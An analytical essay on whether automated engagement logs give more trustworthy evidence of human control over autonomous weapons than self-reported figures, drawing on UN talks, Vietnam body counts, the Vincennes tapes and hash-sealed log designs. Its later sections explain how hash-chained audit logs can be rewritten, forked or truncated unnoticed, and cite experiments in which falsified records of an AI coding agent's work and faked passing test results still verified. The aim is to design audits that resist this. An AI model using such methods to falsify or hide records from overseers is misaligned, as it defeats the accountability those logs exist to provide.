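# Are automated logs of human control over weapons harder to game than self-reported military statistics?

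## What a measure of human control would count, and how it could be gamed

In September 2026, governments agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon, which the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Governments that disagree about how to regulate such weapons still tend to say that people must control them. Austria wants a treaty and Russia sees no case for new restrictions, yet both endorsed human control in the preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia added that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

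An outsider cannot check a promise of human control without some record of what people did, and once there are thousands of records, somebody will want to summarize them in a single number. Such a number, called a human-control metric, represents how well people controlled a set of engagements. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets.

Armed forces have often relied on self-reports, which are figures written by the unit whose performance they measure, and units have inflated them. Enemy body counts are the best-known case. Some proposals for autonomous weapons therefore rely instead on machine logs, which equipment writes automatically as events occur. In one design, the equipment also seals the log against later changes. Whether a number built on such logs is harder to game depends first on what the equipment can record.

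### One engagement, from nomination to assessment

In a hypothetical case, an army unit watches a road with drones, and software that screens the video flags a truck as a probable rocket carrier. An analyst looks at the flag and nominates the truck as a target. The equipment can record the time, the video frame, the software's confidence score and the account the analyst used. It can't directly record her reasons. She may type some into a box, but a typed reason is a self-report, even when it is stored in a machine log.

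A second officer reviews the nomination, checking whether the truck is what the software classified it as and who lives beside the road. The equipment can record which images and maps he opened and how long each stayed on the screen. If an image was open for four minutes, he may have been studying it or talking with a colleague.

The commander then approves the attack, perhaps on a condition, such as waiting until the truck has left the village. A log can contain the time, the credentials, the condition and the version of the target file that the commander had open. But it links the approval to an account, not a person, so when officers at a headquarters share a terminal, one officer's approval may be logged under another's account.

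Machine recording works best during the attack itself, when the weapon can store its release time, position, sensor picture and any abort command. How much a person decides at this step varies widely. A crew that guides a missile onto a truck makes the final choice of target. An autonomous weapon may have received only an area, a time limit and a type of target, in which case the commander approved something broader than an attack on that truck, and the weapon made the final selection.

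After a strike, an analyst studies the footage and writes down what the weapon hit. Although a machine records the footage, a person judges whether the dead were fighters, and often nobody will ever identify them.

One engagement leaves records in several places, and they are more scattered when the force is more networked. Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the nodes that identify, validate and attack a target may all change with the circumstances. Someone has to join the records afterwards. If the drone's file survives but the headquarters' file does not, the record is incomplete. The log's coverage is the share of real engagements that have a complete record, and every metric built on the log depends on it.

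*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Merel Ekelhof, who argued that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, not only at the trigger. If she is right, a recorder that starts at the moment of attack will miss the control people exercised earlier.

### Numbers that might stand for control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person with enough information, time and authority decides on the use of force. UN texts tend to use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Scholars define the idea differently. According to Nayak and colleagues, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that a system is under such control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its outcomes can be traced to a person who understood what it could do. Heather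 Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for diplomats, emphasise deliberate judgement over each engagement. On their view, a log should record each engagement, but on Ekelhof's view, even a flawless record of each one could still omit the planning meeting where people made the decisions that counted.

No metric measures human control directly. Each of the obvious candidates measures one part of the definition, or a sign of that part, that equipment can record.

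| Metric | How an auditor would calculate it | Why a good value may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of engagements with a named approver | Engagements with an identified approver, divided by all engagements | A name shows who had authority, not whether that person thought about the case |
| Median review time | The middle value of the time between opening a target file and deciding | An open file need not be a read file |
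| Information opened | The share of reviews in which the reviewer opened the material on civilian risk | One click opens a file |
| Override rate | Nominations that reviewers rejected or changed, divided by all nominations | A reviewer can reject easy cases to raise the rate |

The override rate is the hardest of these metrics to interpret. If reviewers reject 2% of nominations, the software may be very good or the reviewers may not be paying attention, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The first metric's denominator is all engagements, which cannot be counted from a log that omits some of them.

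Nayak and colleagues have published a scoring scheme of another type, which grades a whole system instead of counting its engagements. It covers only autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that chooses its own targets and actions within limits set by a state. They score each system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted sum:

score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

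Understand measures how well the state has characterised the system's behaviour, and Predict measures whether the state can list the targets in advance. Override measures whether an operator can abort, and Time measures the interval between when an action becomes visible and when it becomes irreversible. Logs fall under the Audit dimension, where a system scores 0 if no record of its individual actions survives the operation, and 1 if the state logs and retains the actions and a body outside the deploying unit can review them.

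The pass mark rises with the danger to civilians. Nayak and colleagues set it at 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. They choose π = 0.85 and R = 15, which gives a pass mark of 0.875. They scored eleven real operations, and none passes. The highest score is 0.66, for the Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon. A hypothetical defensive system they designed to be well governed scores 0.91 and passes.

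That hypothetical system has an Audit score of 0.95. Deleting its logs and changing nothing else would lower its total to 0.815, which is a fail. The logs therefore make the difference between passing and failing, even if nobody reads them. The Audit score depends on whether records exist, survive and are open to outsiders, not on what they contain, so a file full of two-second approvals scores as high as a file full of careful ones. The Time score doesn't correct for this, because it measures how long an operator would have to intervene, not how long anyone spent deciding.

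Conversely, a system with perfect marks on the other four dimensions and no log would score 0.90 and also pass. Nayak and colleagues recognize that a weighted sum lets strengths hide weaknesses, and they require a separate check on each dimension, which at this pass mark would mean an Audit score of at least 0.85. With that check, a system needs a log to pass, but the log's content still adds nothing to the score.

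They acknowledge that the numbers are soft, since the weights are illustrative and the scores come from public technical reporting and government attributions. When they had three separate runs of a language model apply the same scales, the runs agreed closely with one another and put the hypothetical system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the mark. They also give a system the low score on any dimension that public reporting doesn't cover. That rule would be worth keeping in any metric, because it penalizes missing records.

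### What the rules ask states to record

The nearest thing to an international rule comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements that a future instrument might contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December, states that human judgement and control is "needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It lists measures for this: a responsible chain of command, limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and some means of deactivating the weapon in time. Equipment could log compliance with several of these quite easily, but the draft does not require it.

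Under accountability, it does require states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Investigators need evidence, but this clause doesn't require anyone to create it. The clause also takes effect only once someone has decided that an incident may have been a violation, while a metric also needs records of engagements without incident.

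An earlier draft had come a little closer, calling for the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Human Rights Watch objected that the group had deleted this call. The word "traceable" was back by the group's last session, where Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to preserve it and Mexico and Peru also supported traceability. The British delegate did not want the word included. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), she said that it generally refers to reconstructing the life cycle, data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker, and she suggested that "explainable" would do.

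If the British reading of "traceable" is right, whether the word is kept matters less for engagement logs than the dispute over it would suggest. In that sense, a weapon is fully traceable if its engineers can show why it chose its target. A separate record would show who approved the attack and after how long.

In the last days of drafting, the text moved away from detailed duties. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, the chair presented a revised draft in which he had kept the disputed technical terms, with clarifications, and had cut one accountability paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Judging by its place in the draft, this was the paragraph on investigations. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. Austria later regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute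 and that important paragraphs had been removed. The chair's summary, which does not mention a log, says that the report requires control and human judgement, requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", and includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, do not require constant direct human control, and do not oblige a state to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. No other state has to accept that interpretation, but an outside auditor who asked to inspect the software behind a log could expect to hear that argument.

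Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the adopted text weaker than the discussions behind it but sufficient as a basis for negotiating a treaty. AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 states agreed only to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, after some objected to the word "negotiate". That instrument could still include a duty to keep records, but the process needs full consensus, and the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept binding limits.

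Countries could go further in their own rules. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also ties AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles. One of these is traceability, which here too concerns auditable methods, data sources and design documents. An armed force can satisfy provisions like these before a weapon is ever fired, and they do not require it to record who approved which attack.

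### How a unit could improve its number without improving its control

Suppose a state adopts such a metric and judges its units by it. The general warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people have a stake in a measure, it stops being a good measure of what it used to indicate. For a human-control metric, the stake might be a commander's reputation, a weapon's licence to operate, or a government's standing with its allies. People with such a stake could game the metric in four ways.

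The crudest form of gaming is falsification, which means entering a false record or altering a record to make it false. For example, a lieutenant could log in as the absent commander and approve the attack on the truck.

Selective logging omits some events or records them only in part, but what it does record is accurate. For example, a crew might switch off the recorder for the three most doubtful attacks of the night and log the other twenty correctly.

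A unit can game the measure by reclassifying an event, either into a category with looser rules or into one the measure doesn't count. For example, it could record a planned attack as self-defence, which doesn't require a second reviewer.

In a nominal review, someone approves an action and the equipment logs the approval accurately, but that person exercises little or no judgement. For example, a commander could approve forty targets in ten minutes, and the log would show forty approvals.

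A machine log most obviously protects against falsified records. The machine records the time of release itself, so nobody can round it, and a good design makes later changes detectable. But the crew with the switched-off recorder and the commander with his forty approvals can game the measure without entering anything false.

Reclassification falls somewhere in between, because labels are often arguable. One example is the phrase "specific group of targets" in the UN group's description of an autonomous weapon. Before the group adopted its final report, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the phrase. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, that is a specific group. If they have named only a class of targets, and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still fits the description. This implies that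 a weapon sent against a specific group may not fit it. A headquarters that wanted to report fewer autonomous engagements would therefore have a reason to write "the armoured column on the north road" when "armoured vehicles" would be more accurate.

Four features recur in the military statistics that units gamed: the unit reported on itself, the figure affected careers, nobody could independently establish the fact behind the figure, and higher command pressed for a particular result. Automatic recording changes the first. It may not change the others, since an army can promote officers on a logged figure as readily as on a typed one, and a general who wants faster approvals can demand them under either system.

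## How units inflated their own figures, and when a machine record corrected them

The enemy in Vietnam held no front line, so American commanders could not judge their progress by the ground they took. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon, instead used the number of enemy dead, called the body count, as a measure of effectiveness.

### From a firefight to a statistic

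The unit that had done the shooting made the first count of enemy dead. After a fight, a platoon or company leader radioed a number to his battalion, the battalion passed it to the brigade, and so on up to Saigon. Each headquarters added up its subordinates' figures but had no reliable separate count to check the total against, because the enemy was best placed to supply one.

Often nobody counted the bodies. The Viet Cong carried away many of their dead, and artillery and aircraft killed people whose bodies no American ever reached. Officers then estimated the number killed from blood trails or from what a pilot thought he had hit. Going to count could be deadly, and one general, whose comment appears in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died doing it. A lieutenant who guessed instead of sending out a patrol may therefore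 have had a good reason, even though his guess made the statistic less accurate.

Adding up the claims introduced another error. Suppose a company calls in artillery and helicopters, then finds four bodies and reports four dead. The artillery battery estimates six dead and the helicopter crew claims three. If all three are describing the same four men, a headquarters that adds the claims will count thirteen dead, even though no one lied.

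Units could also easily inflate their figures by counting dead civilians as enemy soldiers, because MACV's rules let them record a dead man of fighting age as an enemy soldier even if nobody had found a weapon on him. During Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured fewer than 750 weapons. According to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*, American advisers charged in 1969 that the division had driven up its count by killing civilians, and one US official put the number of noncombatant dead as high as 5,000.

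If the advisers were right, this was worse than padding, because the bodies were real but wrongly recorded as enemy. A camera over the delta might well have confirmed the number of bodies.

As the figure moved up the chain of command, it was increasingly treated as a grade of performance. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted quantitative indicators of progress, and generals wanted to provide them. Douglas Kinnard, MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967, once overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find. The story appears in Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). But Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much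 care, according to HistoryNet.

In 1974 Kinnard, a retired brigadier general and professor of political science, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, from separate brigades up to MACV, and promised them anonymity. Jones (2026), who revisited Kinnard's book *The War Managers* for the US Army War College, reports that 64% of them, or about 111, completed the questionnaire. Of these, 61% called the body counts "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy losses with one's own, a "misleading device to estimate progress". One general described the false reporting as "a blot on the honor of the Army", and another wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

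Kinnard later told *The Washington Post* that 61% had found the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones takes from the book. The survey supports only the weaker wording, because it measured how often generals thought inflation happened, not how large it was. Some of them may also have been thinking of rivals' counts. Even if every general who didn't reply believed the counts were honest, about 39% of all those contacted would still have called them often inflated. The generals' own headquarters had collected the figures and sent them on.

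### A computer that processed opinions

The body count left out most of what the war was about, including whether the South Vietnamese government controlled the countryside. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, the US mission introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to track that control. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet against standard military, political, economic and social criteria. Staff at the province reviewed the grades, and a computer in Saigon compiled them. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes HES as a demographic database combined with monthly surveys, and notes that it was highly controversial at the time.

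The HES computer stored the grades, averaged them and printed reports, but it could not observe a hamlet, so its figures were not machine measurements. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, calls the advisers "embodied sensors" whose observations the system turned into machine-readable data. The phrase is apt, but each adviser also had a superior officer, a limited tour of duty and a view of how the war was going, all of which could affect the grades he gave.

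The Army commissioned a test of the advisers' grades. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited forty districts. In twenty-eight of them, Vietnamese interviewers who hadn't been told the advisers' grades questioned 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into grades on the HES scale and measured how closely these matched the advisers' grades, using a measure on which 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

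| Source compared with the advisers | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Hamlet residents | 0.07 | not compared | not compared |

Pool and colleagues considered the security ratings highly reliable. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.53 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the other. They argued that the comparison ratings also contained errors, which would lower any measure of agreement. This is fair, but it also means that nobody had a firm standard to check the advisers against. The researchers acknowledged that they were testing only whether observers agreed, and they thought it impossible to prove any observer right without an absolute criterion of pacification. They also couldn't interview anyone in the least controlled hamlets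 because it was too dangerous to go there.

The HES did better than the body count on deliberate inflation. An adviser who wanted credit for progress had an incentive to start with low grades and raise them over his tour. Pool and colleagues found no such drift and concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings. But they also found that advisers were more optimistic than the other sources overall, and substantially so about development. A test for drift would not have detected optimism that was steady from an adviser's first day.

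They proposed remedies for unreliable ratings that depended on people rather than a better computer. Advisers should check one source against another, learn more Vietnamese and get transport to the hamlets. Superiors should reward candour instead of progress, and provincial staff should not press advisers over their grades. The same problem arises when a database stores commanders' readiness ratings of their own units, or when an analyst types a post-strike assessment into an engagement log.

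### The tapes from the *Vincennes*

The strongest case for machine records is that of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose instrument data contradicted its crew's account. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the ship fired two missiles at an aircraft that the crew mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

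Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that afternoon that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor and had headed for the ship at high speed on a descending path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988). General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. For his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Fogarty had a second-by-second recording of what the ship's radar and command system had registered, which no investigator of a Vietnam body count had.

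| | Ship's report after the attack | Crowe's briefing | Ship's data tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 7,000 to 9,000 feet at impact | 13,500 feet at impact |
| Flight path | Descending | Descending | Climbing from take-off to impact |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 450 knots | 383 knots at impact |
| Identification signal | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | A civilian code only |

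The airliner had also stayed inside its corridor, which was 20 nautical miles wide. It was a little over three miles from the centreline.

A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, two days after the attack, and the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. Analysts there copied everything except less than 1% of one tape, which they considered non-critical. They could reconstruct the airliner's flight path, the data available at the operators' consoles and many of the operators' button presses. Fogarty's team then built a timeline of the seven minutes between take-off and impact, placing the tape data beside what each witness remembered.

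Recollections and system records differed sharply near the end. One operator recalled seeing an altitude of 7,700 feet when the airliner was 15 nautical miles away, but the system had recorded 11,000. The supervisor responsible for identifying aircraft recalled it descending at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, while the system had recorded it climbing at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots.

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that one of the operators had remembered this reading as if it came from before the attack. The crew had the altitude right at first, and the figure quoted in the ship's radio warnings rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000 and then to 10,000 over about three minutes. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The reports of a descent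 reached him only in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why this had happened. They suggested "scenario fulfillment". An operator had briefly picked up a military identification code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and announced an F-14. After that, the petty officer who was relaying information about the aircraft may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out the range, which really was falling, and his listeners mistook it for the altitude.

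Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the navy's historical office, instead attributes the error to a change of track number. The ship's system first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then changed the number to 4131. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the US Navy jet that now had the number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, statistically compared the system data with witnesses' recollections and also concluded that confusion between two aircraft mattered more than stress. The timeline gives this theory some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected track 4474 and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the ship later reported.

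A critical article that the U.S. Naval Institute published five years after the attack argues that the old number's reappearance cannot explain Rogers's initial decision to fire, because he had already announced his intention. It could still have influenced his final decision. None of these accounts disputes the altitude on the tapes, which gave people who disagreed about almost everything else a shared starting point.

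When the investigators' conclusions leaked in August, Time reported speculation in Washington that the navy was blaming its sailors to protect Aegis, the radar and computer system used to defend its aircraft carriers. The navy owned the system and a navy laboratory examined its data, which gave some reason to doubt the official finding. But the ship's radar wasn't the only evidence that the airliner was climbing. The airliner's transponder was transmitting its own altitude readings, which rose to 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. Crew members on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also remembered the aircraft climbing.

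The inquiry attributed the errors to stress and misreading rather than lying. Fogarty wrote that the captain and his key operators sincerely believed they were engaging a hostile aircraft, and that no one had been negligent. The U.S. Naval Institute article criticizes him for giving no opinion on whether the operators' statements about the descent were truthful. The tapes proved that the statements were wrong but could not show whether the operators believed them, so he had to judge their sincerity from testimony and medical advice.

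The recording also lacked the data that would have been most useful. Analysts could not extract data from the display system that served Rogers and two of his senior officers, so nobody could establish what they had done at their consoles. One of them, Rogers's main adviser on air defence, passed on the reports of a descent, although the readout in front of him would have shown a climb. He testified that the data didn't "mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A perfect recording of his screen would have proved that the correct altitude was available to him, but not that he had noticed it.

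### Where self-report survives

Once the tapes were in the laboratory, the crew could no longer change the record of the airliner's altitude and speed or the time of the missile launch. In Vietnam, units recorded such facts themselves, and every headquarters above them received the unit's version. Units largely lose that control when equipment measures the time and track of an engagement and the record leaves their hands. The tapes would have contradicted officers who invented a diving fighter just as they contradicted officers who sincerely believed in one.

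The sequence of command is harder to capture, but equipment can record much of it. About three minutes before impact, Rogers told the admiral commanding his task force that he meant to engage, and the admiral agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. A log could hold both decisions and their times. This engagement would have looked well controlled on the metrics discussed earlier, because it had two named approvers and about three minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers first becoming aware of a threat and making his decision. But the admiral had no usable live data link and could not check what the ship told him, and Rogers spent most of those minutes dealing with the gunboats.

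The first of the four features, unit self-report, carries over only in part, because it largely disappears from whatever an instrument measures directly but remains wherever a person supplies the entry. In the case of the drone unit and the truck, the release time and position would be like the data on the *Vincennes* tapes. An entry such as "rocket carrier confirmed" or "no civilians nearby" would be like an adviser's grade for a hamlet, however securely the system stored it. A machine log would have made it much harder for a company in Vietnam to invent a firefight, and an auditor could have caught many of the double claims by matching times and places. But people could still have called a dead farmer a guerrilla. A weapon's own data can also leave its results in dispute, as with the claimed successes of the Patriot missile in 1991.

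One accident may not support a general rule. Nobody was grading the *Vincennes* on its tapes, so the crew had no reason to switch off a recorder or plan an engagement around what it would capture. Someone also had to examine the tapes to find the error. The US military sent the tapes to a laboratory, held a week of hearings and flew in two medical specialists because 290 civilians had died. An armed force that logs thousands of engagements a year will not do this for each one, and a false entry that no one checks against the machine data will last as long as an inflated body count did.

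Whoever holds a recording also decides how much of it others see. The tapes contained data on the gun battle as well as the airliner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, they show that the *Vincennes* crossed into Iranian waters at about 9.40 that morning and that the gunboats turned towards the ship only at 9.42. Fogarty's report puts the permission to fire on the boats at 9.41, a minute before they turned, but its public version left out both the crossing and the time of the turn. An international aviation inquiry placed the ship inside Iranian waters that December, but the time of the turn became public only in July 1992, when Crowe, by then retired, mentioned it to a congressional committee.

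## How a sealed engagement log works and who can check it

A 2013 proposal would divide the kind of control the US Navy had over the *Vincennes* tapes. A state would keep the full recording of each attack, and an international body would hold a short code that would reveal any later change to the recording.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann drew up the scheme as members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. They wanted a way to check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons that still allowed remotely controlled ones. The same aircraft can serve as either, and *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that converting it might take no more than a software switch. A state could change the software after an inspection, and few armed forces would let an inspector read it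 at all. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of checking weapons in advance. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the scheme with some changes and still describes it as a concept that needs development and testing.

### From the console to the archive

Suppose the army that found the truck attacks it with a missile from a remotely controlled drone. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that contains an identity code, which they must keep under their control at all times, and the weapon will not fire without both keys. Equipment at the control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, the commands that the console receives, and a second video of the operator's hands on the controls and his view of the console. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select the target,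 if there are several candidates, and another to fire. The recording would then show two deliberate acts instead of one click that could mean either selecting or firing.

The data from just before the selection to the order to fire becomes the primary record of the engagement. In Altmann's later version, the record continues until shortly after the order. The state keeps this record, and nobody outside the state sees it at this stage.

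A separate device at the console then computes the record's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the record changes. One common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Anyone who has the file can quickly recompute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make a different file with the same code. The device stores the hash with the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". They call the device a glass box because anyone can examine its hardware and software.

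The drone also carries a glass box, which detects the launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the engagement, the console's box sends its identifier over the control link, and the drone's box stores it.

If the operator gave the order at 14:03:07 and the missile left at 14:03:09, the times are in the right sequence. If the drone had instead fired by itself at 14:03:09 and the operator had pressed the button at 14:03:12 to cover for it, the console's time would be later than the launch, and an auditor would know that the order could not have caused the shot. The identifier in the drone's box is evidence that this drone was in contact with this console at about that moment.

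The right order is necessary but not sufficient, because the operator may have given valid approval to attack one truck and the drone may then have picked another. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) addresses the same problem for a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. In its worked example, each approval has to name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, so that nobody can apply it to a different message. An approval to attack could likewise name the target, the weapon and a time window, and an auditor could compare these with the drone's data.

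Comparing the times also depends on the clocks. A console clock that is five seconds slow would record 14:03:12 as 14:03:07 and make the drone's own shot look authorised, so somebody has to test the clocks.

Inspectors from an international body set up under the treaty would presumably do that job. They would visit periodically to download the identifiers and check that the boxes worked and were properly installed. Months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year, the body would ask the state for the original record. Under Altmann's proposal, it could choose engagements at random or because something looked wrong, for example because a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or because a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have steered. The body would recompute the hash of the record it received. If the result matched the hash in its archive,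 the record would be the one the state had sealed.

Examiners could then watch the same video the operator watched. They would need to, because Gubrud and Altmann require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Under that rule, the raw video, rather than the software's label "probable rocket carrier", would have to justify the attack on the truck.

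### What a broken chain reveals

Gubrud and Altmann seal each engagement separately. Several recent designs for software logs also link the entries in a hash chain, where each entry's code depends partly on the code before it. In a simple arithmetic version, each new code is the remainder after adding the approval time, written as a number, to ten times the previous code and dividing the sum by 97.

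| Entry | Approval time | Sum | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14 | 0 + 214 = 214 | 20 |
| 2 | 02:31 | 200 + 231 = 431 | 43 |
| 3 | 03:05 | 430 + 305 = 735 | 56 |

Suppose the weapon fired at the second target at 02:30, before the approval at 02:31, and an officer later changes the approval time to 02:29. The second code should now be 41, but the log still has 43. If he changes that code to 41, the third code should be 36, but the log still has 56. To hide one altered entry, he must recompute its code and every code after it.

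This toy rule is far weaker than a real hash. Changing 02:31 to 03:28 produces 43 again, so the check would miss that forgery. Nobody knows how to find such a match for SHA-256.

But an officer who controls the whole log can recompute the codes himself. His new chain of 20, 41 and 36 is consistent, so only someone who had already recorded the original last code, 56, could detect the change. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for software that screens genetic designs, acknowledges that when the same people control both the log and the program that verifies it, the chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without full access, but not a rewrite by those in charge. Cutting entries off the end doesn't even require recomputing, because the first two entries, with codes 20 and 43, form a valid chain by themselves. A verifier therefore also needs to know the latest code or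 how many entries there should be.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 events, with tampering at ten positions. The chain alone revealed an edit or deletion at every position except the last event, because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches revealed tampering there too. Neither method revealed a forked log, in which the keeper maintains two versions, say one for the minister and one for the inspectors. Each version is internally consistent, so the fork can be exposed only if someone else holds an earlier code.

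In the Gubrud and Altmann scheme, no one outside the state has a code until inspectors download it. Until then, the state holds both the record and the console's glass box, so the evidence is only as good as the box's resistance to tampering. If inspectors visit every three months, the state has up to three months to tamper with it. Altmann's version also lets the inspecting body download identifiers remotely, which could cut the delay to hours, but the identifiers may pass through a server that the state runs.

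### What can go wrong before the seal

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. It cannot show that the record was true to begin with, or that the state sealed one for every engagement. Altmann presents hashing as a way to make sure that the information a state hands over is "correct and complete", which is right only if he means that the state hands over the same file it sealed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which applies the technique to business software, makes the "intentionally limited" claim that investigators can distinguish an unchanged file from one that no longer matches.

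*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed by experiment that a hash chain can verify a false record. The researchers took a program that runs an AI coding agent and records the agent's work, added a hash chain, and made the program write a false record in 28 runs. It left out a reply in half the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The chain verified all 28 times. Comparing the record with a second log, which a separate process wrote outside the program, exposed the falsification in all 28 runs. These were short software tasks, very different from combat, but a hash works the same way on any file.

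A recorder that works properly can also log false data. Someone could feed the console an old video, or the drone's software could misreport the launch. Gubrud and Altmann's design lets the box on the weapon detect a launch itself, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. If the box relies only on the signal, software that delays the signal by four seconds can make a launch at 14:03:09 appear to follow an order given at 14:03:12. Launch data from a motion sensor inside the box would be harder to fake.

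Dai and colleagues tried similar tampering, changing failed test results to passes before either the AI model or the record received them. The part of the outside log that covered the model's messages therefore contained the false results. But another part recorded whether each test process had succeeded, and it exposed the false results in all 11 runs that contained them. A second sensor helps most if it measures something different from the first, such as the recoil of a launch, instead of receiving another copy of the weapon's report.

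Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the order, although they think equipment can produce a trail that is hard to forge. A physical key has the same weakness as a shared terminal, since a commander can leave it with the lieutenant overnight. The camera is of limited help because it films the operator's hands, and the commander may be in another building. A fingerprint reader on the key would help show who used it, but it would add another device that can fail in the field.

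Even a correctly identified commander may have had no real chance to stop the attack. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a bare log of actions and times cannot show whether a human was able to intervene. The record must also show who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how long the opportunity lasted. An engagement record could include both, for example by storing when the abort command became available and when it stopped working, but it couldn't show whether the commander used that time to think.

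Many drones now destroy themselves in the attack, along with the box on board. For these weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This saves the record but weakens the comparison, because one station now supplies both sides of it and tampering with that station alone can make them agree. The scheme also needs a working link, so an enemy who jams the link destroys the evidence. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone, so the scheme is weakest where they have a strong reason to use autonomy. Altmann acknowledges that somebody still has to devise the rules for such weapons.

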